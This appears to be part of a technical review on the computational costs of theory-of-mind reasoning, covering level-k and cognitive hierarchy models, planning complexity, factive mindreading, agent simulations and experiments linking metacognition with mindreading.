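Level-*k* reasoning avoids most of this growth by replacing the list of candidate types with a single assumption. A level-0 player acts at random or follows a simple rule. A level-*k* player assumes that everyone else reasons at level *k* − 1 and chooses its best response to their strategies. Because each level has only one strategy per player, the work grows in proportion to *k* instead of exponentially.

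The standard illustration is the beauty contest, a game that researchers now also give to language models. Each player in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. A level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which falls below 1 at the tenth level and approaches 0 as *k* grows. Everyone picks 0 in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

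It is odd for a level-3 player to assume that everyone else has stopped at exactly level 2. The cognitive hierarchy of the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) drops that assumption. As Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, set it out, the share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

f(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!

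Here λ is the average level in the population. A level-*k* player believes the others are spread over all the levels below *k* in the proportions the formula gives. If λ is 1, levels 0 and 1 are equally common, so a level-2 player expects half of the others to average 50 and half to pick 33.3. The expected average is then 41.7, and the player's best choice is 27.8.

| Level | Choice under level-*k* | Choice under the cognitive hierarchy (λ = 1) |
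|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 25.4 |
| Limit | 0 | 25.2 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, deeper reasoning soon makes little difference to a player's choice, because deep reasoners are rare and hardly affect the average. Both schemes depend on what level-0 players are assumed to choose. If level-0 players averaged 80, a level-1 player should pick 53.3, and every choice in the table would shift upwards.

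### Is depth what makes the problem hard?

Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems probably have no such algorithm, although nobody has proved this.

Solving an interactive POMDP with a fixed number of nesting levels is PSPACE-hard if the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead. With no limit, it is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case exactly. Both results already hold for an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Nesting makes the task harder by multiplying the number of such problems to solve.

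Planning for a whole team at once is harder still. In a decentralised POMDP, the agents share a reward and a planner works out a policy for each of them in advance, but each agent can then act only on its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that with two or more agents and a limited number of steps, this problem is NEXP-complete, which means that it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) adds that solving such problems may in practice take double exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

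The number of possible plans grows quickly even in a small problem. Suppose two agents each have three possible actions and two possible observations per step. A three-step plan must specify an action for seven situations: one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 plans per agent and about 4.8 million pairs of plans. With a fourth step, there are 15 situations, about 14 million plans per agent and over 200 trillion pairs. Planning with an interactive POMDP avoids searching through these pairs by first computing the other agent's behaviour and then planning for one agent only.

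Neither result isolates the effect of depth. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) isolates it for a related problem, keeping track of who believes what as events unfold. The method starts with a set of possible worlds and a record of which ones each agent considers possible. An update lists the events that may have taken place and which of them each agent can tell apart. In the Sally-Anne story, the two events are that the marble stayed in the basket and that Anne moved it without Sally knowing. The update makes a copy of each world for each event that could have happened in it. The task is to decide whether a statement, such as "Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket", is true after the last update.

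This problem is PSPACE-complete in general, so van de Pol and colleagues looked for quantities that would make it tractable if they stayed small. Limiting the order of the beliefs did not help, because the problem is NP-hard even for first-order beliefs and a single agent. Limiting both the number of updates and the number of events in each made it tractable, but limiting only one of them did not. With *e* events per update and *u* updates, the number of worlds can grow by a factor of *eᵘ*. With two events per update, that factor is about a thousand after ten updates and a million after twenty.

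Earlier work considered seven quantities, which can be limited in 128 combinations, and left 14 of these open. Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, showed that 12 of the 14 are intractable and two are tractable. The number of updates seems to be the main source of difficulty. If it is unlimited, the problem stays hard even when the other six quantities are small. If it is small, the problem becomes tractable when the number of events per update is also small, or when four other quantities are all limited: the number of agents, the number of basic facts, the length of the conditions for each event and the length of the statement to check. Limiting depth never makes an intractable combination tractable.

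Bolander and Lequen's main example shows why reasoning about deeper layers of knowledge can take little extra computation. Two generals have to attack at the same time and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Each message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. First general B knows the plan, then general A knows that B knows it, and so on. After 20 deliveries there are 20 layers, but the model contains only 22 possible worlds. Checking a deeper statement means following more links between the same worlds.

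This result is compatible with the count of 3,375 nested models because the two concern different tasks. In the logic problem, the input lists every possible event and who could tell which events apart, and no agent has to choose an action. In an interactive POMDP, the program has to find the best action for the agent at each layer, so adding layers takes a lot of computation. A long history takes a lot of computation in both problems, since every turn adds more things that the others may have seen.

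All these results concern worst cases. Van de Pol and colleagues suggest that in everyday situations people may consider only a few changes and a few possible events at a time, which would keep the problem manageable, but they say this needs empirical testing. They also caution that people may find higher-order reasoning difficult for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

### What the shortcuts give up

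The simplest way to save computation is to limit the depth. In the example with three other agents, stopping at depth two instead of three removes 3,375 of the 3,615 models. But a limited agent may mispredict an opponent that reasons at least as deeply as it does. Ana and Ben end up without milk for this reason when both stop at the second order. Whether another layer is worth computing therefore depends on which opponents the agent is likely to meet.

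Another option is to reduce the computation each layer needs. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) makes the computation for the nested models grow in proportion to depth instead of exponentially, but it assumes that the other agent can see the whole environment. An agent that relied on this assumption would fail the Sally-Anne task, as would the 2009 inverse-planning models. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) keeps the nested beliefs but tracks only a random sample of them. Belief updates then take less computation but are less precise, and the number of plans to consider stays the same.

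Merging models can greatly reduce computation without any loss in performance. If two models of Ben predict the same behaviour, Ana's best response is the same whichever is correct, so she needs only one of them. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) tested this in a simulated classroom where a bully decided whether to pick on another child. The bully considered 66 possible teachers, who differed in how much they cared about each of three students, and the teacher had 2,401 possible policies for punishing the students. After merging the teachers who would behave identically, the bully had only four or five left, depending on his own priorities. Across all 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, the teachers used only eight of the policies.

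However, an agent normally has to solve all the models before it can tell which ones predict the same behaviour. Zeng and Doshi reduce this work by skipping any model whose beliefs are close to those of one already solved. This was about ten times as fast as an earlier clustering method, with a similar loss in decision quality. They also tried merging all models that predict the same action at the current step, even if their later actions differ. The number of groups is then at most the number of actions, but the merging usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

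Merging also discards information that may matter later. In the corridor with a café and a bookshop, an observer who only wants to avoid a collision can treat all walkers heading left alike. If one later asks for directions, the observer needs to know whether that walker wants coffee or a book.

An agent can also skip the layers of modelling and play its part in a Nash equilibrium. In the beauty contest, this means picking 0, which is a poor choice against people who stop after a few steps. If the average is 30, the target is 20, and anyone who picks a number near 20 beats the player who picked 0. There may also be several equilibria to choose from, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it believes that others will depart from it.

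Zhu, Pan and colleagues' 2025 framework learns how deeply the others reason. It starts with an estimate of λ, the average level in the cognitive hierarchy, and revises it after each round. If the starting estimate is *a*/*b* and the opponent then plays at levels *k*₁ to *kₘ* over *m* rounds, the new estimate is

λ = (*a* + *k*₁ + … + *kₘ*) / (*b* + *m*)

With *a* = *b* = 2, the agent's first estimate of the opponent's level is 1. It rises to 1.8 after three rounds in which the opponent plays at levels 2, 2 and 3. The agent solves one decision problem per level. It does this only once if it assumes that everyone is exactly one level below it, but if it uses the full hierarchy, it must solve the problems again whenever its estimate changes.

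An exact best response to a mixture of levels would again require solving a POMDP, so the framework approximates it by calculating how good each action would be if the opponent's level were known, then averaging over the levels. An agent that plans this way gives an action no extra value for revealing the opponent's level. The framework also replaces a varied list of goals and beliefs with a single number. It needs to identify the level behind each move, which is not always possible. In the milk example, first-order and third-order reasoners both buy a carton. Zhu, Pan and colleagues presented the framework without experiments.

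Tasha Kim's *Geometric Belief Spaces*, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, avoids nesting by representing the beliefs of a whole group as a single point in a continuous space. The point moves as agents adjust their beliefs towards their observations and towards the beliefs of a few neighbours. In tests with up to 40 agents, the time for an update grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.95, compared with 1.80 for a method with two layers of nesting, so doubling the number of agents makes an update take about 1.9 times as long with Kim's method and 3.5 times as long with the nested one.

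The method avoids the regress by representing only first-order beliefs. Its agents also share their beliefs with their neighbours, whereas agents that cannot communicate would have to infer them. Averaging everyone's beliefs was faster still, and in a search task with 15 agents both methods succeeded in 80% of trials. When many observations were misleading, 95% of agents using Kim's method settled on the correct option, compared with 76% under averaging. Each of these success rates comes from only ten trials, and Kim puts the likely variation at around 20 percentage points.

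## How much modelling of others is worth its cost?

A more detailed or deeper model of another agent is worth having only if it improves decisions more than using the same memory and processing elsewhere would. An agent can save memory and processing by recording less about what others believe, by reasoning through fewer layers of beliefs about beliefs, or by not modelling others at all.

### Tracking knowledge instead of beliefs

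An observer could save memory by keeping one version of the room and marking which facts in it Sally knows, instead of storing a second version for her beliefs. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, call this factive mindreading, because people can only know things that are true. A factive observer can represent whether Sally knows where the marble is, but would need belief-based mindreading to represent that she thinks it is in the basket.

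Quillien and Taylor-Davies asked which approach suits an observer with limited capacity. In their task, an item goes into one of several boxes at random, and an actor may or may not see which one. Sometimes the item then moves to a randomly chosen box, possibly the same one, without the actor noticing. The actor wants the item and picks a box. If the actor saw the item go in, it picks that box about 90% of the time, and otherwise it picks at random. An observer who has seen everything has to predict the actor's choice.

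The observer condenses what it sees into a summary, *Z*, and uses this to predict the actor's choice, *Y*. The input, *X*, consists of three facts: whether the actor saw the item go in, whether the item moved, and which box it started in. The best summary is the one that maximises

I(*Y*; *Z* | *S*) subject to I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *C*

Here *S* is the item's current location and *C* is the observer's capacity. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. This is a version of the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for finding the most useful summary of a limited size.

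The first expression counts only what *Z* adds for an observer who already knows *S*. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that the observer tracks the item anyway, perhaps because it also wants the item, and can reuse that information without using extra resources. The observer can then use "the actor knows" to make a prediction by looking up where the item is.

The main example has three boxes. The actor sees the item go into one of them with probability 0.2, and a switch happens with probability 0.05. A switch puts the item in a different box two times out of three, so the actor has a false belief in 0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.7%, of encounters.

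| Situation | Share of encounters | Where the actor tends to look | What a factive observer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor did not see the item go in | 80% | Any box | Any box |
| The actor saw it, and it stayed put | 19% | The box with the item | The box with the item |
| The actor saw it, and it moved to another box | 0.7% | The original box | Any box |
| The actor saw it, and it left and returned to the same box | 0.3% | The box with the item | Any box |

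A factive observer predicts wrongly in only 1% of encounters. The next table shows the capacity each strategy would need in this example if the observer carried it out without error, and how much of the achievable improvement in prediction it would bring.

| What the observer records | Capacity needed | Share of achievable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0% |
| Whether the actor knows where the item is | 0.70 bits | 94% |
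| The same, plus the actor's belief if it missed a switch | 0.80 bits | 100% |
| The actor's belief whenever it saw the item go in | 1.04 bits | 100% |

Recording whether the actor knows takes less than one bit because the actor usually doesn't know. Adding the actor's belief in the rare cases when it missed a switch provides the last 6% of the improvement, but with about half as much improvement per bit. Storing a belief every time the actor saw the item go in takes still more capacity and predicts no better, because the actor is right in most of those cases and the observer's own knowledge of the location is enough.

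The strategies that Quillien and Taylor-Davies computed follow this pattern. With a capacity of 0.5, the best observer tracked, with some errors, whether the actor knew, but not what it believed. The observer recorded beliefs only above a threshold capacity, and the change could be abrupt. With five boxes, the best summary jumped from two states, knowledge and ignorance, to seven, as the observer added a belief state for each box. When false beliefs were rare, even observers with ample capacity mostly recorded knowledge or ignorance, and stored a belief only when the actor had missed a switch.

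### When beliefs are worth tracking

Factive mindreading loses its advantage when false beliefs are common. If switches happened half the time in the example above, tracking knowledge alone would bring only 47% of the achievable improvement. Storing the belief every time would then take slightly less capacity than first checking for a switch (1.04 bits compared with 1.08). Belief tracking is also more worthwhile when actors usually see the item go in, because someone who never saw it has no belief to get wrong. It is less worthwhile when there are more boxes, because each belief then takes more information to record.

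The result also depends on the observer being able to model the world without penalty. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies penalised the observer for tracking the item's location, factive mindreading no longer emerged. A robot that has to find the item itself already has this information. A program that only predicts the actor would have to collect it separately, and might do better to record where the actor last saw the item.

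Some mistakes that animals make fit the account. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques have trouble predicting what someone will do when that person's belief is true by luck, as when an item leaves a box unseen and then returns. They do better when the person has seen everything relevant. The low-capacity observer makes the same mistake because it marks the actor as "ignorant" when the item leaves and cannot restore the earlier status when the item returns. An observer with no capacity does better here because it always favours the item's actual location. Young children fit less well, since they tend to predict that Sally will look where the marble really is, while the low-capacity observer expects her to look almost anywhere. Quillien and Taylor-Davies also chose the frequencies in their example rather than measuring how often real animals or people hold false beliefs.

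The model includes the effort of forming a summary but not of turning it into a prediction. In a preliminary check, Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that the prediction step took more effort for belief-based strategies, so including it would probably favour factive mindreading further. Recursion is a more serious omission. The actor does not model the observer, so the model contains no beliefs about beliefs. An actor that did model the observer might pretend not to know where the item is, and the observer could then no longer rely on signs of ignorance.

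### Do deeper models earn more?

Simulations in which agents of different depths compete can show how much an agent gains from an extra layer of modelling. Vidal and Durfee (1998), in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, simulated a market based on a digital library at the University of Michigan, where programs bought and sold information services. Eight sellers bid to supply five buyers, who discovered the quality of a purchase only after paying. A 0-level agent learned by trial and error which prices worked best. A 1-level agent predicted what others would do from their past actions. A 2-level seller assumed the others reasoned like 1-level agents. The 1-level agents attributed no goals or beliefs to anyone, so many later researchers would call them zero-order.

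Even a 1-level seller needed shortcuts, because with ten possible prices, a full record of who was buying and what each seller bid would cover 500 million combinations. The seller instead kept separate records of the prices each rival had recently offered and the prices each buyer had recently accepted.

When all the sellers offered the same quality, prices settled down and a lone 1-level seller had no advantage over its 0-level rivals. When quality varied, prices kept changing and the 1-level seller won more often. Its share of wins rose linearly with volatility, the fraction of auctions in which the price changed. A 1-level seller could learn directly from its rivals' bids. A 0-level seller learned more slowly because it had only its own profits to learn from, but this did little harm in a stable market. An agent might therefore use volatility to estimate whether modelling others is worthwhile,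 though the size of the benefit also depended on the spread of prices and on the other agents in the market.

The advantage disappeared when the buyers were 1-level too. These buyers remembered which sellers had delivered good quality. The 1-level seller still tried to charge them more, as if they were 0-level, and earned less than a similar 0-level seller. Its profits also fell as other sellers adopted 1-level models. Once more than four used them, a remaining 0-level seller earned more than a comparable 1-level one.

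A 2-level seller won the overwhelming majority of auctions against 1-level rivals, including some with slightly better goods. But Vidal and Durfee gave it perfect models of the other agents and deducted nothing from its profits for the much greater computation it needed. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the gain from the extra level of modelling than to an estimate of the gain in practice.

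De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested greater depths in four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors, with agents that had to learn about their opponents. A zero-order agent expects its opponent to repeat past choices. If Ana has just played paper, a zero-order Ben plays scissors. A first-order Ana anticipates this and plays rock, and a second-order Ben anticipates that and plays paper. The agents could act at a lower order than their maximum if the lower order's predictions proved more accurate.

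First-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents in most conditions, and second-order agents beat first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones. A fourth order brought almost no benefit, and in rock-paper-scissors the agent that learned faster usually won.

One possible explanation was that three actions allow only three different predictions, so deeper agents run out of new ones. De Weerd and colleagues tested this with a five-action version, but the returns still fell. They also fell in a five-round bidding game in which each player could use each of five tokens only once. On a scale from −1 to 1, the third-order agent's average score in this game exceeded 0.1 only against a second-order opponent that did not learn at all.

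De Weerd and colleagues attribute the small benefit of third-order theory of mind to how the opponent reacts. A second-order agent tries out first-order and then second-order predictions. When its third-order opponent starts to play like a second-order agent, none of these predictions work, so the second-order agent loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a zero-order agent. The third-order agent adjusts, the second-order agent's predictions work again, and the cycle repeats. The third-order agent's model is deep enough to describe its opponent, but the opponent keeps changing how it plays before the agent can take full advantage.

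Memory can also help an agent more than theory of mind does. In rock, paper, scissors, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from representing its mental states, though in the bidding game theory of mind brought benefits that memory did not. Returns also diminish outside games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same researchers, found that first- and second-order theory of mind helped agents make better trades, but that returns diminished beyond the second order.

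### Why shallow reasoners survive

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, showed that shallow reasoners can survive evolution even when deeper reasoning carries no biological penalty. If deeper reasoning usually wins in competition, such a penalty might seem necessary to stop evolution from favouring ever deeper reasoners. The paper's simulations had learning agents of orders zero to four play two repeated games. In hide and seek, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the battle of the sexes, both players do better if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one.

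In hide and seek, the deeper agent always outperformed the shallower one, although it gained less as the gap in depth grew. A deeper agent must distinguish more possibilities, including how deeply its opponent reasons and how its opponent learns, which makes its predictions less accurate. Devaine and colleagues call this an "informational cost". A faster processor would not remove it, because the agent would still have to learn more from the same observations.

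In the battle of the sexes, agents gained no advantage from going beyond second-order theory of mind. Pairs of zero-order agents and pairs of first-order agents failed to coordinate, much as Ana and Ben did over the milk. First-order agents scored highest of all when they met a partner of a higher order.

Devaine and colleagues then let each type become more or less common according to its average payoff. When every encounter was competitive, the shallower types died out one after another and only the fourth-order agents, the deepest in the simulation, remained. When every encounter was cooperative, the population settled into a stable mixture of first- and second-order agents. First-order agents do very well among second-order agents but badly among their own kind, so they spread when rare and decline when common.

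When encounters were a mixture of competitive and cooperative, the population still consisted mostly of first- and second-order agents, provided cooperation was common enough. It needed to be less common when the agents had more rounds to learn about each other. Adding agents that played a Nash equilibrium, or that repeated whatever had worked before, barely changed this result except in very short games. But the result comes from only two games that both reward players for predicting each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best response in a single round is always to defect, agents of every order defected, so deeper modelling made no difference.

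Shallow reasoners can also survive in other evolutionary models. Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, studied populations of level-*k* players and found that lower levels survive alongside higher ones under plausible conditions. An earlier version, Mohlin (2009), describes the surviving types as relatively unsophisticated, which fits how people play unfamiliar games. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Limited reasoning evolved there too, but one of the conditions was that players sometimes made reasoning mistakes.

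### When should an agent stop reasoning?

In these evolutionary models, each agent has a fixed maximum depth. A more flexible agent could reason more deeply when more is at stake. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) models players who behave as if they compared the benefit of each further step of reasoning with its cost. The cost depends on the player's ability, and the benefit depends on the game's payoffs. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, a later study that builds on this model, explains that the value of a step is essentially the largest improvement in payoff it could bring.

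Suppose Ana again considers five possible types of opponent at each layer, and the computation for each model takes 0.02 points off her score. She is playing rock, paper, scissors, where a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so changing her move can improve her result by at most 2 points.

| Layer | Models to solve | Cost | Worth it for at most 2 points? | Worth it for at most 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
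| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 25 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 125 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 625 | 12.5 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 3,125 | 62.5 | No | No |

Ana stops after two layers of modelling. If the stakes were ten times as high, she would stop after four. Each layer takes five times as much computation as the one before, so even a large increase in the stakes justifies only a little more depth.

The largest possible improvement usually overstates the value of another step. Even at the higher stakes, Ana would gain little on average from a third layer of reasoning if it rarely changed her choice. If a further layer improves her result by the full 2 points only one time in ten, the expected gain is 0.2 points, so she should stop after the first layer. To apply this stricter rule, she needs to know roughly how often another layer would help, and she may not be able to tell without working through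 it. She could learn this from earlier games, as a seller in Vidal and Durfee's market could learn from price volatility.

Alaoui and Penta also distinguish how deeply a player can reason from how deeply the player thinks the opponent reasons. In the beauty contest, a player who can reason four steps but expects everyone else to stop after one should pick 22.2, the level-2 choice. A low-level choice therefore doesn't prove that the player can't reason further.

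### Deciding whether to model at all

Before choosing how deeply to model something, an agent has to decide whether to treat it as another mind at all. It may not need to if the situation repeats often enough for it to learn what works. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012) describes vervet monkeys that were losing a fight with another group. One of them sometimes gave the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scattered. The caller may have understood how the others would react, or it may only have learned that the call helps in a fight. The paper argues that theory of mind has an advantage in new circumstances, because an agent can apply what it already knows about others' preferences, while an agent that has only learned which actions work has to learn again.

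Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide the use of theory of mind into two steps. An agent must first decide whether it is needed and how many layers to use, then make the right inference at that depth. It can model minds unnecessarily, fail to model them when it matters, or choose the right depth and reason badly. They argue that most tests of language models check only the inference, because the question itself reveals that someone's beliefs matter. For example, asking what John thinks Mary thinks leaves little doubt about the depth required.

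To check this, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how many layers were needed to answer 100 questions from each of two existing tests. It was right for 92% of the questions on the first test and 86% on the second, or 100% and 92% when it could write out its reasoning first. It scored the same whether or not it saw the stories. Earlier researchers had found that a related model, GPT-4, correctly answered only 59% of the first test's questions themselves. These models are now old, but the flaw is in the questions. A high score on such a test does not show that a model would think of someone's beliefs without being prompted to, as an agent acting on its own would have to.

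People's results can change considerably depending on whether they model their opponent at all. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (2014), Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau had people play repeated games against programs that modelled them. Participants who believed they were playing against each other beat the more sophisticated programs, while those who believed they were gambling, as in a casino, lost to them. Believing that there was someone to model was enough to improve people's results, without adding a layer to an existing model.

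Agents can also model others too much. In simulations described in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, some agents that reasoned deeply about others saw deception in random behaviour.

People seem to use theory of mind less when their attention is elsewhere. Heavy mental load can disrupt adults' tracking of beliefs, and Quillien and Taylor-Davies note that adults under load make errors like those of their factive observers. People also answer questions about what someone knows at least as quickly as questions about what someone believes, which would be surprising if they always worked out the belief first and then checked whether it was true. In *Minimal theory of mind*, Butterfill and Apperly suggest that adults under load may rely on a simpler system that does not represent beliefs as such.

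## Do self-modelling and other-modelling draw on the same resources?

If a demanding task can disrupt people's ability to track others' beliefs, keeping track of oneself might disrupt it too. An agent among other agents has to judge how far to trust its own information while predicting what the others will do, and it may not have the resources to do both well.

An agent's models of itself and of others may compete for the same limited processor, so that work on one takes time or attention away from the other. They may also interfere with each other, as when an agent holds two views of the same situation and mixes them up. Or the agent may reuse one model, which makes the other easier to build or run. Reuse is easy to mistake for competition, because two abilities that rely on the same machinery tend to fail together.

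| Relation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared processor | Ana is so busy working out what Ben believes that she misjudges how sure she is of her own memory. | One task suffers when the other gets harder, even if they concern unrelated things. |
| Interference | Ana knows the milk has run out and forgets that Ben does not. | Errors appear when the two views differ, and they lean towards one of the views. |
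| Reuse | Ana predicts Ben by asking what she would do in his place. | Gaining or losing one ability changes the other. |

More processing capacity would help Ana if she were short of attention, but it might not stop her from confusing her own view with Ben's. The relations can also occur together. If Ana uses one mechanism to model both herself and Ben, she saves memory, but she may have to run the models one at a time.

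### One system or two?

Psychologists call the ability to represent one's own mental states metacognition. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people learn about their own beliefs and intentions by applying their theory of mind to themselves. They interpret their own behaviour, inner speech and mental images much as they would someone else's behaviour, but so quickly that they don't notice. He accepts that people can observe their own perceptions and mental images directly. Part of his evidence is that people often confabulate, sincerely attributing to themselves attitudes they do not have. This is easier to explain if they infer their attitudes than if they observe them directly.

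The philosophers Nichols and Stich (2003) instead proposed that people use separate brain networks to attribute mental states to themselves and to others. The networks might use the same concepts, such as the concept of a belief, but damage to one could leave the other intact. The philosopher Goldman (2006) held that self-knowledge comes first. On his account, people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's situation and attributing the resulting mental state to that person. Self Other-Modelling networks do something similar when they run their own policy from another agent's position.

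These accounts make different predictions about whether people judge themselves less accurately while also judging someone else's state of mind. They also make different predictions about autistic people, who often have difficulty with theory-of-mind tests.

| Account | Does a simultaneous theory-of-mind task make self-knowledge less accurate? | Do autistic people have more trouble judging their own knowledge? |
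|---|---|---|
| One system | Yes | Yes |
| Two systems | No | No |
| Self-knowledge first (Goldman) | Yes | No |

Goldman's account implies that self-modelling and other-modelling share some resources but not all, because it treats theory of mind as self-knowledge plus imagination. Judging someone else would occupy the self-knowledge system, but a person who had difficulty only with imagination could still know their own mind.

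The predictions in the middle column are less decisive than they look, because two separate systems could both need working memory, the small store in which people hold and rearrange information for a few seconds. The systems would then slow each other down even if they shared nothing specific to modelling minds.

### Judging oneself while judging someone else

The most direct test comes from Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. In their second experiment, 160 adults picked which of two patches on a screen had more pixels or was a lighter shade of blue. Half then answered "Are you confident?" They won 30 pence for a correct choice if they said "yes" and 10 pence if they said "no", and lost the same amounts for an incorrect choice. The other half picked a triangle or a circle instead, with the same payoffs, and their instructions never mentioned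 confidence. Researchers have used gambling tasks of this kind to argue that monkeys monitor their own uncertainty.

In each half, 40 people did only this. The other 40 also listened to short phrases through headphones and chose which of two words, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", described the speaker's state of mind.

The measure of self-knowledge takes some explaining. A statistic called *d*′ describes how well a participant can tell the two patches apart. A second one, meta-*d*′, describes how well their confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to be equally informative. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of the two:

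efficiency = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

An efficiency of 1 means a participant's confidence is as informative as the standard model predicts from their perception, and 0 means their confidence does not distinguish correct answers from mistakes. Noise in the estimates can push the ratio above 1 or below 0.

On the confidence task, average efficiency was 1.52 for people doing only that task and 0.02 for people who were also judging voices. People could tell the patches apart equally well in both conditions. On the gambling task, efficiency fell only from 1.33 to 1.08, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

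Any second task might have had the same effect, so Nicholson and colleagues ran a third experiment with two new groups of 31 people. Both groups did the confidence task while judging whether each speaker was male or female. One group heard the original phrases, and the other heard flatly spoken versions with the words in reverse order, which gave few clues to anyone's state of mind. Neither group's efficiency differed significantly from that of people with no second task.

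These results favour a shared resource, but the evidence is weaker than the fall from 1.52 to 0.02 suggests. The standard deviations were 2.20 and 3.98, so the difference was only about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.47). The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.01, although its averages and standard deviations give about 0.04. The Bayes factor was 3.34, meaning the data were about three times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none.

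A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. Someone with a *d*′ of 0.1 and a meta-*d*′ of −0.8 would have an efficiency of −8, and replacing one typical participant with this person would lower the average of a group of 39 by more than 0.2. Each participant completed only 60 trials, which makes such values more likely. Dividing the group's average meta-*d*′ by its average *d*′ reduces this problem, and the results then look quite different:

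| Second task | Average efficiency | Average meta-*d*′ | Average meta-*d*′ divided by average *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 1.76 | 1.34 |
| Speaker's state of mind | 0.02 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Speaker's sex, original phrases | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| Speaker's sex, reversed phrases | 1.73 | 1.43 | 1.23 |

By this measure, judging the speaker's sex from the original phrases did nearly as much harm as judging the speaker's state of mind. Even with the published measure, the evidence for a difference between those two groups was weak (Bayes factor 1.41). One possible reason, which Nicholson and colleagues had anticipated, is that people pick up a speaker's feelings automatically. That would explain why the reversed phrases did less harm. But the reversed phrases also had less meaning to process, so a general distraction would explain it too.

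The control groups were not part of the original experiment, so the researchers could not randomly assign people to the voice task or the control tasks. People in the control groups were also about four years older on average. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between emotion words that change every time may simply be harder than repeatedly answering "male" or "female".

An earlier experiment makes this a serious possibility. Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, had students rearrange letters into alphabetical order in their heads while they located a faint pattern on a screen and rated their confidence. When students had four jumbled letters to remember instead of one, metacognitive efficiency fell from 0.74 to 0.54 in one version of the experiment and from 0.68 to 0.46 in the other. Four letters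 already nearly in order had no such effect, so the drop came from rearranging the letters rather than remembering them.

Putting things in alphabetical order doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind. Comparing two emotion words with a phrase just heard also requires people to work on the contents of memory, so the voice task may have disrupted confidence judgements in the same way. Together, the two studies support the idea of a shared processor, but they don't show that it is used only for thinking about minds. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to either a theory-of-mind task or a non-social task that puts the same demands on working memory, and comparing the two.

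The evidence from autism points more towards reuse, because it concerns a lasting difference in ability and involves no second task. In Nicholson and colleagues' first experiment, 25 autistic children and adolescents had an average efficiency of 0.51 on the confidence task, compared with 1.45 for 25 others of similar age and IQ. The autistic group did no worse on the gambling task. A one-system account predicts these results, but autism might also affect two separate systems. Or difficulty with self-knowledge might cause the difficulty with other minds, which would fit a version of the self-knowledge-first account that Goldman did not defend. *The future of metacognition research*, a 2024 review, notes that the evidence on self-knowledge in autism is mixed.

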